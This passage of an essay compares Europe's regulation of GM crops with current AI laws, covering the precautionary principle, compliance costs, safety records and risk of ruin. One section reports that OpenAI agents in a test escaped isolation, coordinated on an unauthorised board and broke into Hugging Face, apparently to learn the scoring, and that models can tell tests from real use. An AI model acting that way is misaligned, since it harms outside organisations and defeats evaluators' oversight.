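Campaigners had been questioning genetic engineering since the 1980s, when most of the public had barely heard of it. Their arguments alone can't explain why opinion changed in the late 1990s. The wording of the law can't explain it either, because the directive that names the precautionary principle came after the halt had begun. Reviews in the United States also slowed sharply around that time, though the rules there contained no such principle.

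The mad cow crisis explains the timing better. In March 1996 the British government admitted that the cattle disease BSE had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. GM food reached European shops soon afterwards, and Dolly the cloned sheep was announced in February 1997. BSE and Dolly may have made people less willing to believe officials who said that another unfamiliar food was harmless, although neither had anything to do with the safety of GM crops.

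Lost trust after the mad cow crisis does not explain the differences between countries well. Britain was at the centre of the crisis, but opposition there in 1999 was lower than in France or Greece. The British government also became a fairly reliable supporter of GM crops, withholding its vote in only three of 36 first-round ballots between 2007 and mid-2013. Austria, by contrast, never voted in favour in the second round. The voting rules let a few determined governments block everyone else. Lost trust may explain why opinion shifted across Europe, but national politics and these rules explain much better why the restrictions became so strict and lasted so long.

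The claim that early oversight was weak is also doubtful. The Commission proposed its first GM law in 1988, and the EU had an approval system from 1990, years before GM food reached the shops. CAST, an American association of agricultural science societies, notes that the United States, Canada and the EU all adopted strict rules between 1986 and 1994, and that supporters defended them partly as a way to win public acceptance. Early rules were evidently not enough to build trust, since Europeans rejected the crops that Americans came to accept. Europe's serious failure of oversight had involved beef, not GM crops.

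In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, September 2026), John Thornhill warns that without stronger safeguards, any disaster could set off a public backlash and lead governments to overreact with regulation. On this view, someone who wants AI to develop quickly should support safeguards now.

The GM case supports part of his argument, because it shows that a backlash can lead to restrictions that outlast the public's fear by many years. That gives an industry good reason to avoid one. But a scare over beef, not a disaster with a GM crop, set off the European backlash, so better safeguards on GM crops could not have prevented that scare. They could have helped only if people had trusted the regulator when it said that these crops were different from beef.

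The EU tried to build that kind of trust after the crisis by creating EFSA, a scientific body independent of governments and industry. For more than a decade afterwards, governments deadlocked over crops that EFSA judged safe. Thornhill could reply that EFSA came too late, because positions had already hardened by 2002. That is plausible, but the record also fits the view that a good regulator makes little difference once governments think opposing a technology will win votes. Testing these explanations against each other would require a country that had a trusted food regulator before 1996 and then went through the same scare.

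## Whether AI rules work like GM rules

People who cite GM crops against AI regulation assume that AI rules will delay products much as Europe's approval system delayed finished crops.

The main AI laws in the EU and the United States mostly don't work like GM crop rules. None of them requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The comparison fits a few parts of the EU's AI Act better, and proposals for licences or a pause better still.

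### AI laws in December 2026

The AI Act mostly sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The "high-risk" uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and helping decide who gets a loan. Developers of systems for these uses will have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

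A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, whatever people do with them. The European Parliament and national governments added this chapter to the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers updated in October 2026. The Act takes effect in stages:

- 2 February 2025: bans on the first eight practices
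- 2 August 2025: duties for developers of general-purpose models
- 2 August 2026: most other rules, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models
- 2 December 2026: a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, and a deadline for older AI systems to start marking their output as AI-generated
- 2 December 2027: requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring
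- 2 August 2028: requirements for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed them in July. Developers needed technical standards to know how to comply, and Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. In the regulation's preamble, EU legislators conceded that these delays had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

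California's frontier model law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the law sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

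Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, and it will not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

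Congress has not replaced these state laws with a national one. President Trump has sought to override state rules by executive order, but such an order cannot repeal a state statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that they might not act quickly.

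### Five points of comparison with GM approval

| | GM crops in the EU | High-risk AI uses in the EU | Most capable AI models in the EU | Frontier models in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | Laboratory method | Intended use | Powerful abilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Permission before release | Required | Not required for most listed uses; some systems need an outside check | Not required, but the developer must notify the Commission | Not required |
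| Burden of proof | Developer supplies evidence of safety | Developer shows that the system meets set requirements | Developer must show that a model above the threshold is an exception | Developer discloses its safety plans |
| Who can block a product | Member states and the Commission | National authorities, usually after release | The Commission, usually after release | No approving body |
| How the rule changes | New EU law | New EU law, with some changes by the Commission | The Commission can move the threshold | State legislatures; New York's financial regulator can add rules |

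The AI Act comes closest to GM approval where it requires an outside check. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers assess their own systems for most listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside check unless the developer has fully applied published standards. AI in a regulated product goes through the checks that the law for that product requires.

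Even these outside checks differ from GM approval, because politicians don't vote on the result. The developer of a biometric system can usually choose any approved testing body, so it could avoid a slow one. But the Commission can extend outside checks to the other high-risk uses without a new law. If it did so before there were enough testing bodies, developers could face long queues.

For the most capable models, the burden of proof resembles the one in the Wingspread statement. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It may then argue that the model still poses no "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from very capable models. If it fails to show this, the Commission treats the model as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

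A seed company that could not satisfy the regulator could not sell its seed, but an AI developer that loses its argument can still release the model if it takes on more duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce the risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can later ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but only after someone has found a reason to do so.

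Official delay also has different effects under the two sets of rules. GM crops stayed off the market when governments were late in deciding on them, whereas AI products stayed on sale because the EU postponed its rules when the standards bodies were late with the AI standards. High-risk AI systems already on the market when the rules begin will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

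The EU has also revised its AI law much faster than its GM law. It amended the AI Act less than two years after the Act came into force, but after the 2001 GM directive it took 25 years to adopt lighter rules for some edited plants. The AI Act amendment relaxed some rules but also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent.

This speed is reassuring, but the Parliament and national governments moved quickly because many of them worried about Europe's competitiveness and few voters objected. They had to agree to the AI amendments, just as they had to agree to change GM law. If the public turned against AI as it did against GM crops, the same procedure could keep strict rules in place for decades.

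The computing threshold is easier to change because the Commission can update it by a delegated act, a secondary rule that takes effect unless the Parliament or the governments object. Governments that disagree therefore can't block an update by abstaining, as they could in a vote on a GM crop.

### Reporting duties, licences and pauses

GM crops faced a licensing system and, for more than five years, a halt on new approvals. Their history is good evidence about those two kinds of rule but poor evidence about reporting duties. A company that has to publish its safety plans spends staff time on them, but it can release its model the day it publishes them because it doesn't have to wait for a government to answer an application.

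Opponents of AI regulation have a strong case against requiring a licence to release frontier models, which would be a form of pre-market authorisation. Licensing could be slow even if politicians didn't obstruct it, since the American review of GM crops slowed sharply without any vote by governments. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, so even the 210 days that the American review took at first could leave a model out of date by the time it reached customers.

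A pause most resembles the European halt. The governments behind the halt wanted to wait for EU rules on labelling and tracing. The EU adopted those rules in September 2003, and the next approval came in May 2004. AI standards have also been delayed. If the EU had kept AI hiring software off the market until all its standards were ready, the software would still be unavailable. Supporters of a pause can limit the delay by setting an end date, as the March 2023 letter did with six months, but that date can arrive before anyone has solved the problem that led to the pause.

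Opponents can reply that reporting duties are a first step towards licensing, because regulators will use what they learn to demand more. That could happen, but so far New York has narrowed its law and the EU has postponed much of its own. The GM argument is therefore much stronger against proposed laws than against existing ones.

### Whether to regulate models or their uses

Critics of process-based GM rules can make the same complaint about a computing threshold, because the amount of computation describes how a developer made a model. Suppose two models are equally good at breaking into computers, but one took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and the other took 1.1 × 10²⁵. The EU presumes that only the second has dangerous abilities. The law firm Pinsent Masons raises this problem in connection with DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for training strong models cheaply.

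Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation at Victoria University of Wellington, objects to general rules for AI models on broader grounds. She makes her case in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024) and in an interview in *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024). She compares AI with medicines rather than GM crops.

She argues that precautionary testing suits a medicine because the people at risk are the ones who take it, and trials can find a safe dose. A general-purpose model has abilities its developer did not foresee, and other people decide what to build with it. A developer that releases its model openly may not know who those people are. No test before release can cover everything they might do. Early limits may therefore block good uses, miss bad ones, and give the public a false sense of security.

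Howell's example is the rule that a man with a flag had to walk in front of early cars. People knew that runaway horses were dangerous at speed, so they restrained the car, although a driver could control a car better than a horse. Pedestrians also learned to watch for the man instead of the car, and were unprepared when cars began driving without him. Howell would regulate specific applications case by case and rely on existing law for much of the rest.

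Some of her case is out of date. She says high-risk systems need approval before sale under the AI Act, but most developers will assess their own systems. She also counts a proposed EU directive on AI liability among the burdens, but the EU has since withdrawn it. To show that harm was rare, she cited a Stanford report's count of 123 AI incidents in 2023. That count includes only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded, and AI models could do far less then without a person directing them.

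Her main point is stronger, but it can also support rules for models. If nobody can foresee what people will do with a model, legislators can't write a complete list of dangerous uses. Suppose a model can break into a hospital's computers. Laws on hiring software or credit scoring would not apply, and a law against hacking would apply only after the break-in, and only if the police could find the culprit. The developer could test for that ability once, before thousands of other companies built products on the model. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk reflects this reasoning, since it covers harms that come from a model's powerful abilities and can spread through the products built on it.

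A model can also do damage before anyone uses it commercially. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that in October 2026 the European Commission was looking into reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had accessed outside organisations during testing. METR, which evaluates AI models, had investigated one such incident, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A law that covered only the sale and use of AI products would not have applied to that test.

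Howell could answer that ordinary laws on negligence and computer crime already apply to a break-in, whoever causes it. She could add that testing a model by itself is unreliable, because its abilities depend partly on the tools that other companies connect to it. Both points are fair reasons to regulate uses as well as models, but they don't show that rules for models are useless.

The GM comparison supports use-only regulation less than advocates of such regulation suppose. The alternative to a process-based rule is a product-based rule, which for AI could apply to any model with a dangerous ability, much as Canada reviews plants with novel traits. The difference between regulating traits and regulating uses hardly matters for a GM crop, because a gene for insect resistance does one job. But a general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs, so a law regulating its abilities would be very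 different from one regulating its uses.

The EU's rule for models is already partly product-based. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can add a model below the computing threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets the test, which the developer can try to rebut. The developer of a GM crop needed approval even if everyone agreed that the plant was harmless.

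The amount of computation used to train a model is also a better clue to its danger than the gene-transfer method is to a crop's. Scientists can use the same method to add a vitamin or a poison, whereas models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so they know whether they will cross the threshold before there is a model to test.

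California's trigger is closer to the GM error. Its definition covers weak models above the threshold and misses strong ones below it. As developers learn to get more from each operation, more of the dangerous models will fall below the threshold. For now the mistake would place a fairly small burden on developers, since crossing the threshold means only paperwork. The burden would be much heavier if a legislature required a licence at the same threshold.

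### What AI rules have cost so far

The available estimates of compliance costs are much lower for AI systems than for GM crops. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a range of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, which it attributes to the European Commission. Song (2026), in a Korean article on the postponed EU rules, gives about €29,300 per system each year. Even the low estimate for a GM crop, $7.1 million for an insect-resistant maize, is more than a hundred times larger. However, a company may have many AI systems, and it must reassess a high-risk system after any substantial change it did not plan for.

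These figures are forecasts, because the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027. They also measure only what a company would spend, leaving out the benefits lost if companies abandon products or keep them out of Europe, and any harm the rules prevent.

The rules for particular uses have drawn some of the strongest complaints. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU demands too much from high-risk systems and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". Moving the rules from models to uses therefore isn't enough to make regulation light.

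A fixed cost burdens small firms most. A bill of €40,400 would take a fifth of the revenue of a firm that earns €200,000 a year, but only 0.2% of the revenue of one that earns €20 million. Howell predicted that compliance would leave only wealthy companies in the market, which is plausible because GM approval costs favoured large seed companies. EU legislators accepted part of this complaint in July. They softened a duty to train staff in AI because it burdened smaller enterprises, and they let all small and medium-sized firms use a simpler quality management system. But these concessions came before the main requirements apply, so they can't be used to estimate how many firms those requirements would have driven out.

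Frontier model laws are less likely than GM rules to hurt small developers directly. New York's original bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version dropped that condition but kept the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which is still far beyond most start-ups.

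Companies have kept some AI products out of Europe, but the best-known cases are poor evidence against the AI Act. In 2024 Apple delayed Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU until the following spring, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld a Llama model that could interpret images, and complained of unpredictable European regulation, mainly over the use of personal data for training. European users lost something in both cases, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. A company in a dispute with regulators also has a reason to blame them for a delay.

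The EU's duty to mark AI-generated output is an early example of how a rule can do harm that compliance estimates leave out. Anthropic complied by adding a watermark to the text its Claude models write. The models slightly favour some words over others, in a pattern that someone with the right key can detect in a long enough passage. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt criticised the rule in August 2026. He thinks people will use the watermark to accuse writers of cheating when they have used AI reasonably, for example to edit their own work.

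The EU's code of practice does not require a mark on text that a model has only corrected or translated, as Masnick acknowledges. Anthropic marks such text anyway, and does so worldwide, saying it has no durable way to limit the mark to users covered by EU law. Masnick doubts this, since websites often restrict features by country. If he is right, some of the harm he blames on the EU results from Anthropic's own choice. He also predicts false accusations but gives no count of them.

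Masnick also argues that the rule addresses a danger that largely hasn't materialized, because few deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI) have fooled people. This is too sweeping, because deepfakes can cause harm without fooling anyone. The EU added its ban on AI-made sexual images because people were already widely using such tools to abuse others, and the victims suffer even if nobody believes the pictures are real. But watermarking text doesn't help those victims, so his objection to marking text still holds.

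The watermark also resembles a GM food label in that both show how a product was made but not whether it is harmful. European supermarkets dropped GM ingredients in the late 1990s after customers came to distrust them, although the food was legal to sell. If readers come to treat any sign of AI as proof of dishonesty, writers may likewise give up useful tools, even though no regulator has delayed those tools.

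## What the GM safety record says about warnings over AI

Critics of AI rules say Europeans were wrong to distrust GM crops, because the harms they feared never came. That is mostly true of eating GM food but less true of growing it. Even where it is true, one false alarm may be weak evidence about whether the next warning is wrong.

### Health

The fullest review is still the 2016 report of the National Academies, for which a committee of 20 heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 documents and comments. The committee compared the GM foods then on sale with their conventional counterparts and found no differences that "implicate a higher risk to human health safety". This is narrower than a finding that GM food is harmless, because it covers only risk relative to conventional food, and only crops on the market at the time, nearly all of which were modified just for insect resistance, herbicide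 tolerance or both. The committee added that any new food, GM or not, may have subtle effects that careful study misses.

Some of the evidence came from animals. A typical feeding trial uses so few rodents that it can easily miss a real difference, but the committee judged that the trials together showed that GM food had not harmed the animals. Livestock records from before and after GM feed was introduced showed no ill effects either.

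To assess human health effects, the committee compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where most people had not. It found no sign that GM food had made cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism or food allergies more common. European caution about GM food made this comparison possible, but the comparison is crude because other differences between the two continents could hide a small effect.

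Later reviews have not overturned the finding. *Genetically Modified Plants in Agriculture*, a review from June 2026, describes direct harm to health from eating GM crops as negligible, though most of the feeding studies it covers lasted 90 days or less. In *Comprehensive risk assessment revealed some physiological indicators responding to various GM-crop consumption*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) pooled 58 feeding studies of maize, rice and soybean, nearly all on rats. Animals that ate GM maize had slightly heavier livers, and those that ate rice with altered nutrients had slightly heavier kidneys. The liver difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out two studies, and they found no reports of diseased organs. They had 25 measurements to check in three crops, so about four differences could have appeared by chance even if the crops had no effect.

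*Genetically modified foods and human health* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the year each of 27 countries authorised GM food with the year its cancer trends changed. It found no consistent pattern. The overall cancer trend shifted 21 years before authorisation in Nigeria and 22 years after it in Argentina. This is a weak test, because the year of authorisation is a poor guide to how much GM food people ate. The paper also contradicts itself on whether India grows GM crops. The study adds little to the committee's finding.

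The main remaining health dispute is about glyphosate, a weedkiller that many herbicide-tolerant crops survive. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it in 2015 as probably carcinogenic to humans, but the European Food Safety Authority then judged it unlikely to cause cancer. Kim and colleagues note a few studies that suggest a possible link with a type of lymphoma, but these mostly measured exposure to the herbicide, not consumption of GM food.

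### Resistant weeds and insects

Weeds exposed to the same herbicide year after year tend to evolve resistance to it. The National Academies found that this had happened with glyphosate in many places. Insects have also adapted to Bt crops, which make their own insecticide. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* counts at least 26 cases, in 11 species and seven countries, in which resistance in the field has made a Bt crop less effective. Only three cases had been reported in 2005, according to *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops*. In India, resistant pink bollworm is now widespread on GM cotton.

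American regulators foresaw that insects could evolve resistance to Bt crops. They required the plants to make enough toxin to kill partially resistant insects, and required farmers to keep a "refuge" of conventional plants nearby, where ordinary insects breed. A rare, fully resistant insect that survives in the GM field will probably mate with one from the refuge. Their offspring inherit only partial resistance, so the toxin kills them. The National Academies found that this strategy had delayed resistance, which appeared on farms that lacked refuges or grew plants with too little toxin.

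Resistance is a real harm, but it mostly means that farmers lose some of the crop's benefit, and conventional spraying causes it too. The committee found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused wider environmental problems. Fields of Bt crops tended to have a greater variety of insects than conventional fields treated with insecticide. The hardest case was the monarch butterfly, whose caterpillars feed on milkweed, which glyphosate kills. Studies had not shown that the herbicide caused the butterfly's decline, but researchers disagreed about whether it had contributed.

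### Whether testing made the crops safe

A good safety record could mean that the crops were never dangerous, or that tests kept the dangerous ones off the market. The second has clearly happened at least once.

Soybeans are low in methionine, a nutrient that animals need, so the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred gave them a gene for a methionine-rich protein from the Brazil nut. In *Identification of a Brazil-nut allergen in transgenic soybeans*, Nordlee, Taylor and colleagues (1996) tested the soybean on people allergic to Brazil nuts. In blood samples from eight of nine people, antibodies attached to the Brazil-nut protein in the soybean. The three people who also had skin-prick tests all reacted to the GM soybean but not to ordinary soybean. Pioneer, which had paid for the study, dropped the soybean long before any product reached the market, according to TIEE, an ecology teaching journal.

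This danger was unusually easy to find because scientists already knew that Brazil nuts cause allergies and could ask allergic people for blood. StarLink, an insect-resistant maize, was much harder to test because it made Cry9C, a protein that nobody was known to be allergic to. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed StarLink in animal feed and industrial products but not in human food. According to the EPA, its outside advisers reported in February 2000 that there was still not enough data to tell whether Cry9C was an allergen.

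That September, a laboratory working for a campaign group found StarLink DNA in taco shells from a shop. StarLink was approved only for animal feed and industrial use, but it had entered the human food supply because grain handlers mixed it with other maize after harvest, a common practice according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Recalls, buybacks and lawsuits cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the American maize crop lost an estimated 7% of its value for at least a year, according to the University of Hawaii.

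The CDC's *Executive Summary* reports that 28 people had apparent allergic reactions and had eaten maize products that may have contained Cry9C. A government laboratory developed a test for antibodies to the protein and used it on these people's blood, on blood stored from before StarLink entered the food supply, and on blood from people with other severe allergies. None of the samples showed an allergic response to Cry9C.

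The CDC still could not completely rule out an allergy. The scientists had no blood from anyone known to be allergic to Cry9C, so they could not confirm that the test would detect such an allergy. Some food allergies also leave no detectable antibodies. The CDC concluded that these difficulties showed the importance of checking GM foods for allergens before people eat them. The EPA (2007) later said that no scientific evidence linked StarLink to allergic reactions.

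Critics of precaution can fairly say that StarLink cost an enormous amount of money, though nobody has shown that it made anyone ill. But the episode also shows why waiting for evidence of harm is a poor substitute for testing. Once people had eaten the maize, investigators could not clearly determine whether it had harmed even 28 patients. The restriction to animal feed had also failed, because nobody had a reliable way to keep the maize separate from the food supply. A rule that limits an AI model to certain uses could fail in the same way if the developer cannot control what customers do with the model.

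Other warnings rested on much weaker evidence. In the late 1990s the researchers Ewen and Pusztai reported that a GM potato had damaged the guts of rats, and the claim aired on television a year before it appeared in a journal. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* calls the research flawed and points out that nobody had applied to sell the potato. It adds that standard toxicity tests would have caught any such effect before approval. This is a good answer to the warning, but it depends on someone running those tests.

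Nobody knows how many harmful GM crops testing has stopped, and one soybean is too little evidence to tell. Most of the safety record comes from North and South America, where farmers planted crops after developers had tested them and officials had reviewed them. The record therefore supports testing followed by approval, but not European governments' refusal to approve crops that had passed their safety assessment. It also does not show that the crops would have been safe without testing.

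### Why the choice of precedent matters

Even if the fear of GM crops had been a false alarm in every respect, it would be only one case, and the people who cite it know how it ended. Someone who wants strict AI rules can choose asbestos or leaded petrol instead and reach the opposite conclusion. In 1898, a British factory inspector reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last types until 1999. Scientists warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, after workers making the lead additive had died, but it was still sold somewhere in the world until 2021.

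Opponents of AI rules cite other supposed false alarms besides GM crops. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* quotes Elon Musk's remark that AI is "summoning the demon" alongside a 16th-century vicar's warning that printing would "root us out". Printing is an odd example of a false alarm, since it helped to split the vicar's church within decades. Other writers have listed scares over coffee, electric blankets, computer screens and fluoride in drinking water. Lind adds Covid. Supporters of regulation can cite tobacco, thalidomide and the ozone layer as cases where the danger was real. Neither list shows how often warnings turn out to be right.

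In 2013 Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tried to do better. Writing for the European Environment Agency, they collected 88 cases that critics had called overregulation or needless scares, and checked each against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the suspected risk was not real. Only four cases passed. Their full list breaks down as follows:

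| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, ozone loss, mercury in fish |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones, GM crops |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
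| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight |

Two of the four false alarms led to responses that had little in common with restrictions on a new technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more maize planted in case a crop disease returned as badly as the year before. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. About 40 million people were vaccinated, and by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The other two false alarms, over saccharin and food irradiation, do resemble the GM case. Saccharin had to carry a cancer warning, and American regulators were slow to allow food irradiation.

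Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their numbers are good evidence that critics of regulation have overcounted false alarms, since 28 of the supposed false alarms involved real risks. The numbers can't show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false, because the cases came from the critics' lists of false alarms, not from a sample of all warnings.

Their test also makes false alarms hard to find. They count a warning as a false alarm only if scientists are confident there was no risk, which is difficult to establish, while fairly limited harm is enough for them to count a risk as real. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some highly sensitive mountain forests, whether or not the wider fears were justified. Of the 32 cases they considered settled, one in eight was a false alarm. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

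One part of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* listed GM crops among the cases that were still undecided, along with the separate fear that Bt maize would harm monarch butterflies. Another part, quoted by the Nature Institute, went further and warned that weak risk assessment of GM crops could repeat the mistakes made over asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease.

The National Academies' report came out three years later. The fear of eating approved GM crops would now probably meet Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm, while the environmental fears would not. That would only raise their count of false alarms from four to five. But the EU's 25-year wait for lighter rules counts against their claim that governments can quickly notice and correct overregulation.

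Even a perfect count of past warnings would give only a starting point, and good evidence about a particular technology should outweigh it.

### The evidence on AI at the end of 2026

People who warn about AI now have more evidence than campaigners against GM food had in the late 1990s. The evidence then was thin. Campaigners could point to a disputed rat study and a soybean that its developer had abandoned.

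The most serious incident so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which METR investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). The OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

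The incident confirms the specific warning that agents pursuing an ordinary goal may break out of their limits and work together in ways their developer did not intend. It is not evidence that AI agents want to harm people, and it was far from a catastrophe. The danger of the Brazil-nut soybean also came to light in testing, but that test harmed nobody, whereas OpenAI's test led to an attack on another organisation.

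There is also evidence against some of the warnings, including the common one that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This seriously undermines the claim that the chatbots of 2025 had already made laboratory skill unnecessary. But a trial of this size can miss a modest effect, as a small GM feeding trial can. The models are also more than a year old, and the trial did not test what AI can do for a trained biologist.

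The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by a large international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also gives both sides something to cite. It judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, although they were improving in relevant areas. It also warned that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, so testing might miss a dangerous ability before release. GM crops never posed this problem, because a soybean's allergens do not depend on whether it is being tested.

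The claim that people who warn about AI have no better evidence than opponents of GM crops had is therefore out of date. There is now a documented attack involving AI agents that exceeded their limits. The evidence on AI-assisted biological weapons is still mixed. The evidence on human extinction is indirect because nobody can observe that harm in advance, so people have to judge whether smaller failures would grow into larger ones as AI becomes more capable.

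Some warnings about AI also come from the companies that sell it, whereas seed companies told Europeans that GM crops were safe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Companies don't usually say such things about their own products. A sceptic can reply that the warning also makes the product look powerful, and that strict rules might keep out smaller competitors. Those motives are plausible, but many researchers with nothing to sell signed the same statement.

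The people who build a technology can still be wrong about its dangers, and the best example comes from genetic engineering itself. In 1974 leading biologists, including some who had helped develop the methods of combining DNA, asked their colleagues to halt certain experiments. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The feared outbreaks never came, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years as scientists learned more. An accelerationist can cite this as a false alarm raised by the experts themselves. It also did much less harm than Europe's, because the pause was short and the rules were soon relaxed.

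## How the size of the worst case changes the comparison

The Asilomar pause delayed some experiments by only months, so it did not have to prevent much harm to be worthwhile. A longer or broader restriction has to prevent more. Under a break-even rule, a restriction is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of a disaster, multiplied by the loss from that disaster, exceeds the value of the benefits the restriction delays.

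### The break-even rule

In a hypothetical example, a restriction delays $200 billion of benefits. If the worst case is a food harm costing $50 billion, the restriction cannot be worth it, because even preventing a certain disaster would save only $50 billion. If the worst case is a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the restriction is worth it if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points.

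The rule counts only how much a restriction reduces the risk, not how large the risk is. Suppose the chance of the $100 trillion disaster is 5%. Lowering it to 4.5% prevents an expected loss of $500 billion, which is enough to justify the delay, but lowering it to 4.9% prevents only $100 billion, which isn't. A restriction that only adds paperwork prevents no loss, however terrible the disaster would be. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous therefore has to show that a particular restriction would reduce the danger.

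Bans on GM crops do badly when their cost is weighed against the harm they might prevent. Hansen and Wingender estimated that the bans cost the world $69 billion in lost harvests in 2019. If the bans cut the chance of a GM disaster that year by 0.1 percentage points, they would have broken even only if the disaster would have cost at least $69 trillion. The StarLink recall cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most opponents of GM crops never claimed that the danger was anywhere near that large, but a few claimed it was unlimited.

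### Ruin, and the case against GM crops

Ruin is a loss so complete that no recovery is possible, such as human extinction. A gambler can win back a partial loss but can't keep playing after losing everything. This makes small risks of ruin more serious when people take them repeatedly. If each attempt carries a chance *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin at some point in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 0.1% risk grows to about 9.5% over 100 attempts and about 63% over 1,000.

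Taleb and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, used this reasoning to condemn GM crops. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a risk analyst who became famous for writing about rare, extreme events. The argument runs as follows:

1. When harm stays local, people can recover and learn from it, so governments should weigh costs against benefits in the usual way.
2. Ruin lasts for ever, so its cost is infinite. An infinite cost multiplied by any chance above zero outweighs every finite benefit. Where ruin is possible, whoever proposes an activity must therefore show with near-certainty that it is safe.
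3. GM crops could cause ruin because they reproduce, cross with wild plants and end up in food that almost everyone eats.
4. A good safety record does not help, because evidence of ruin would arrive too late to use.

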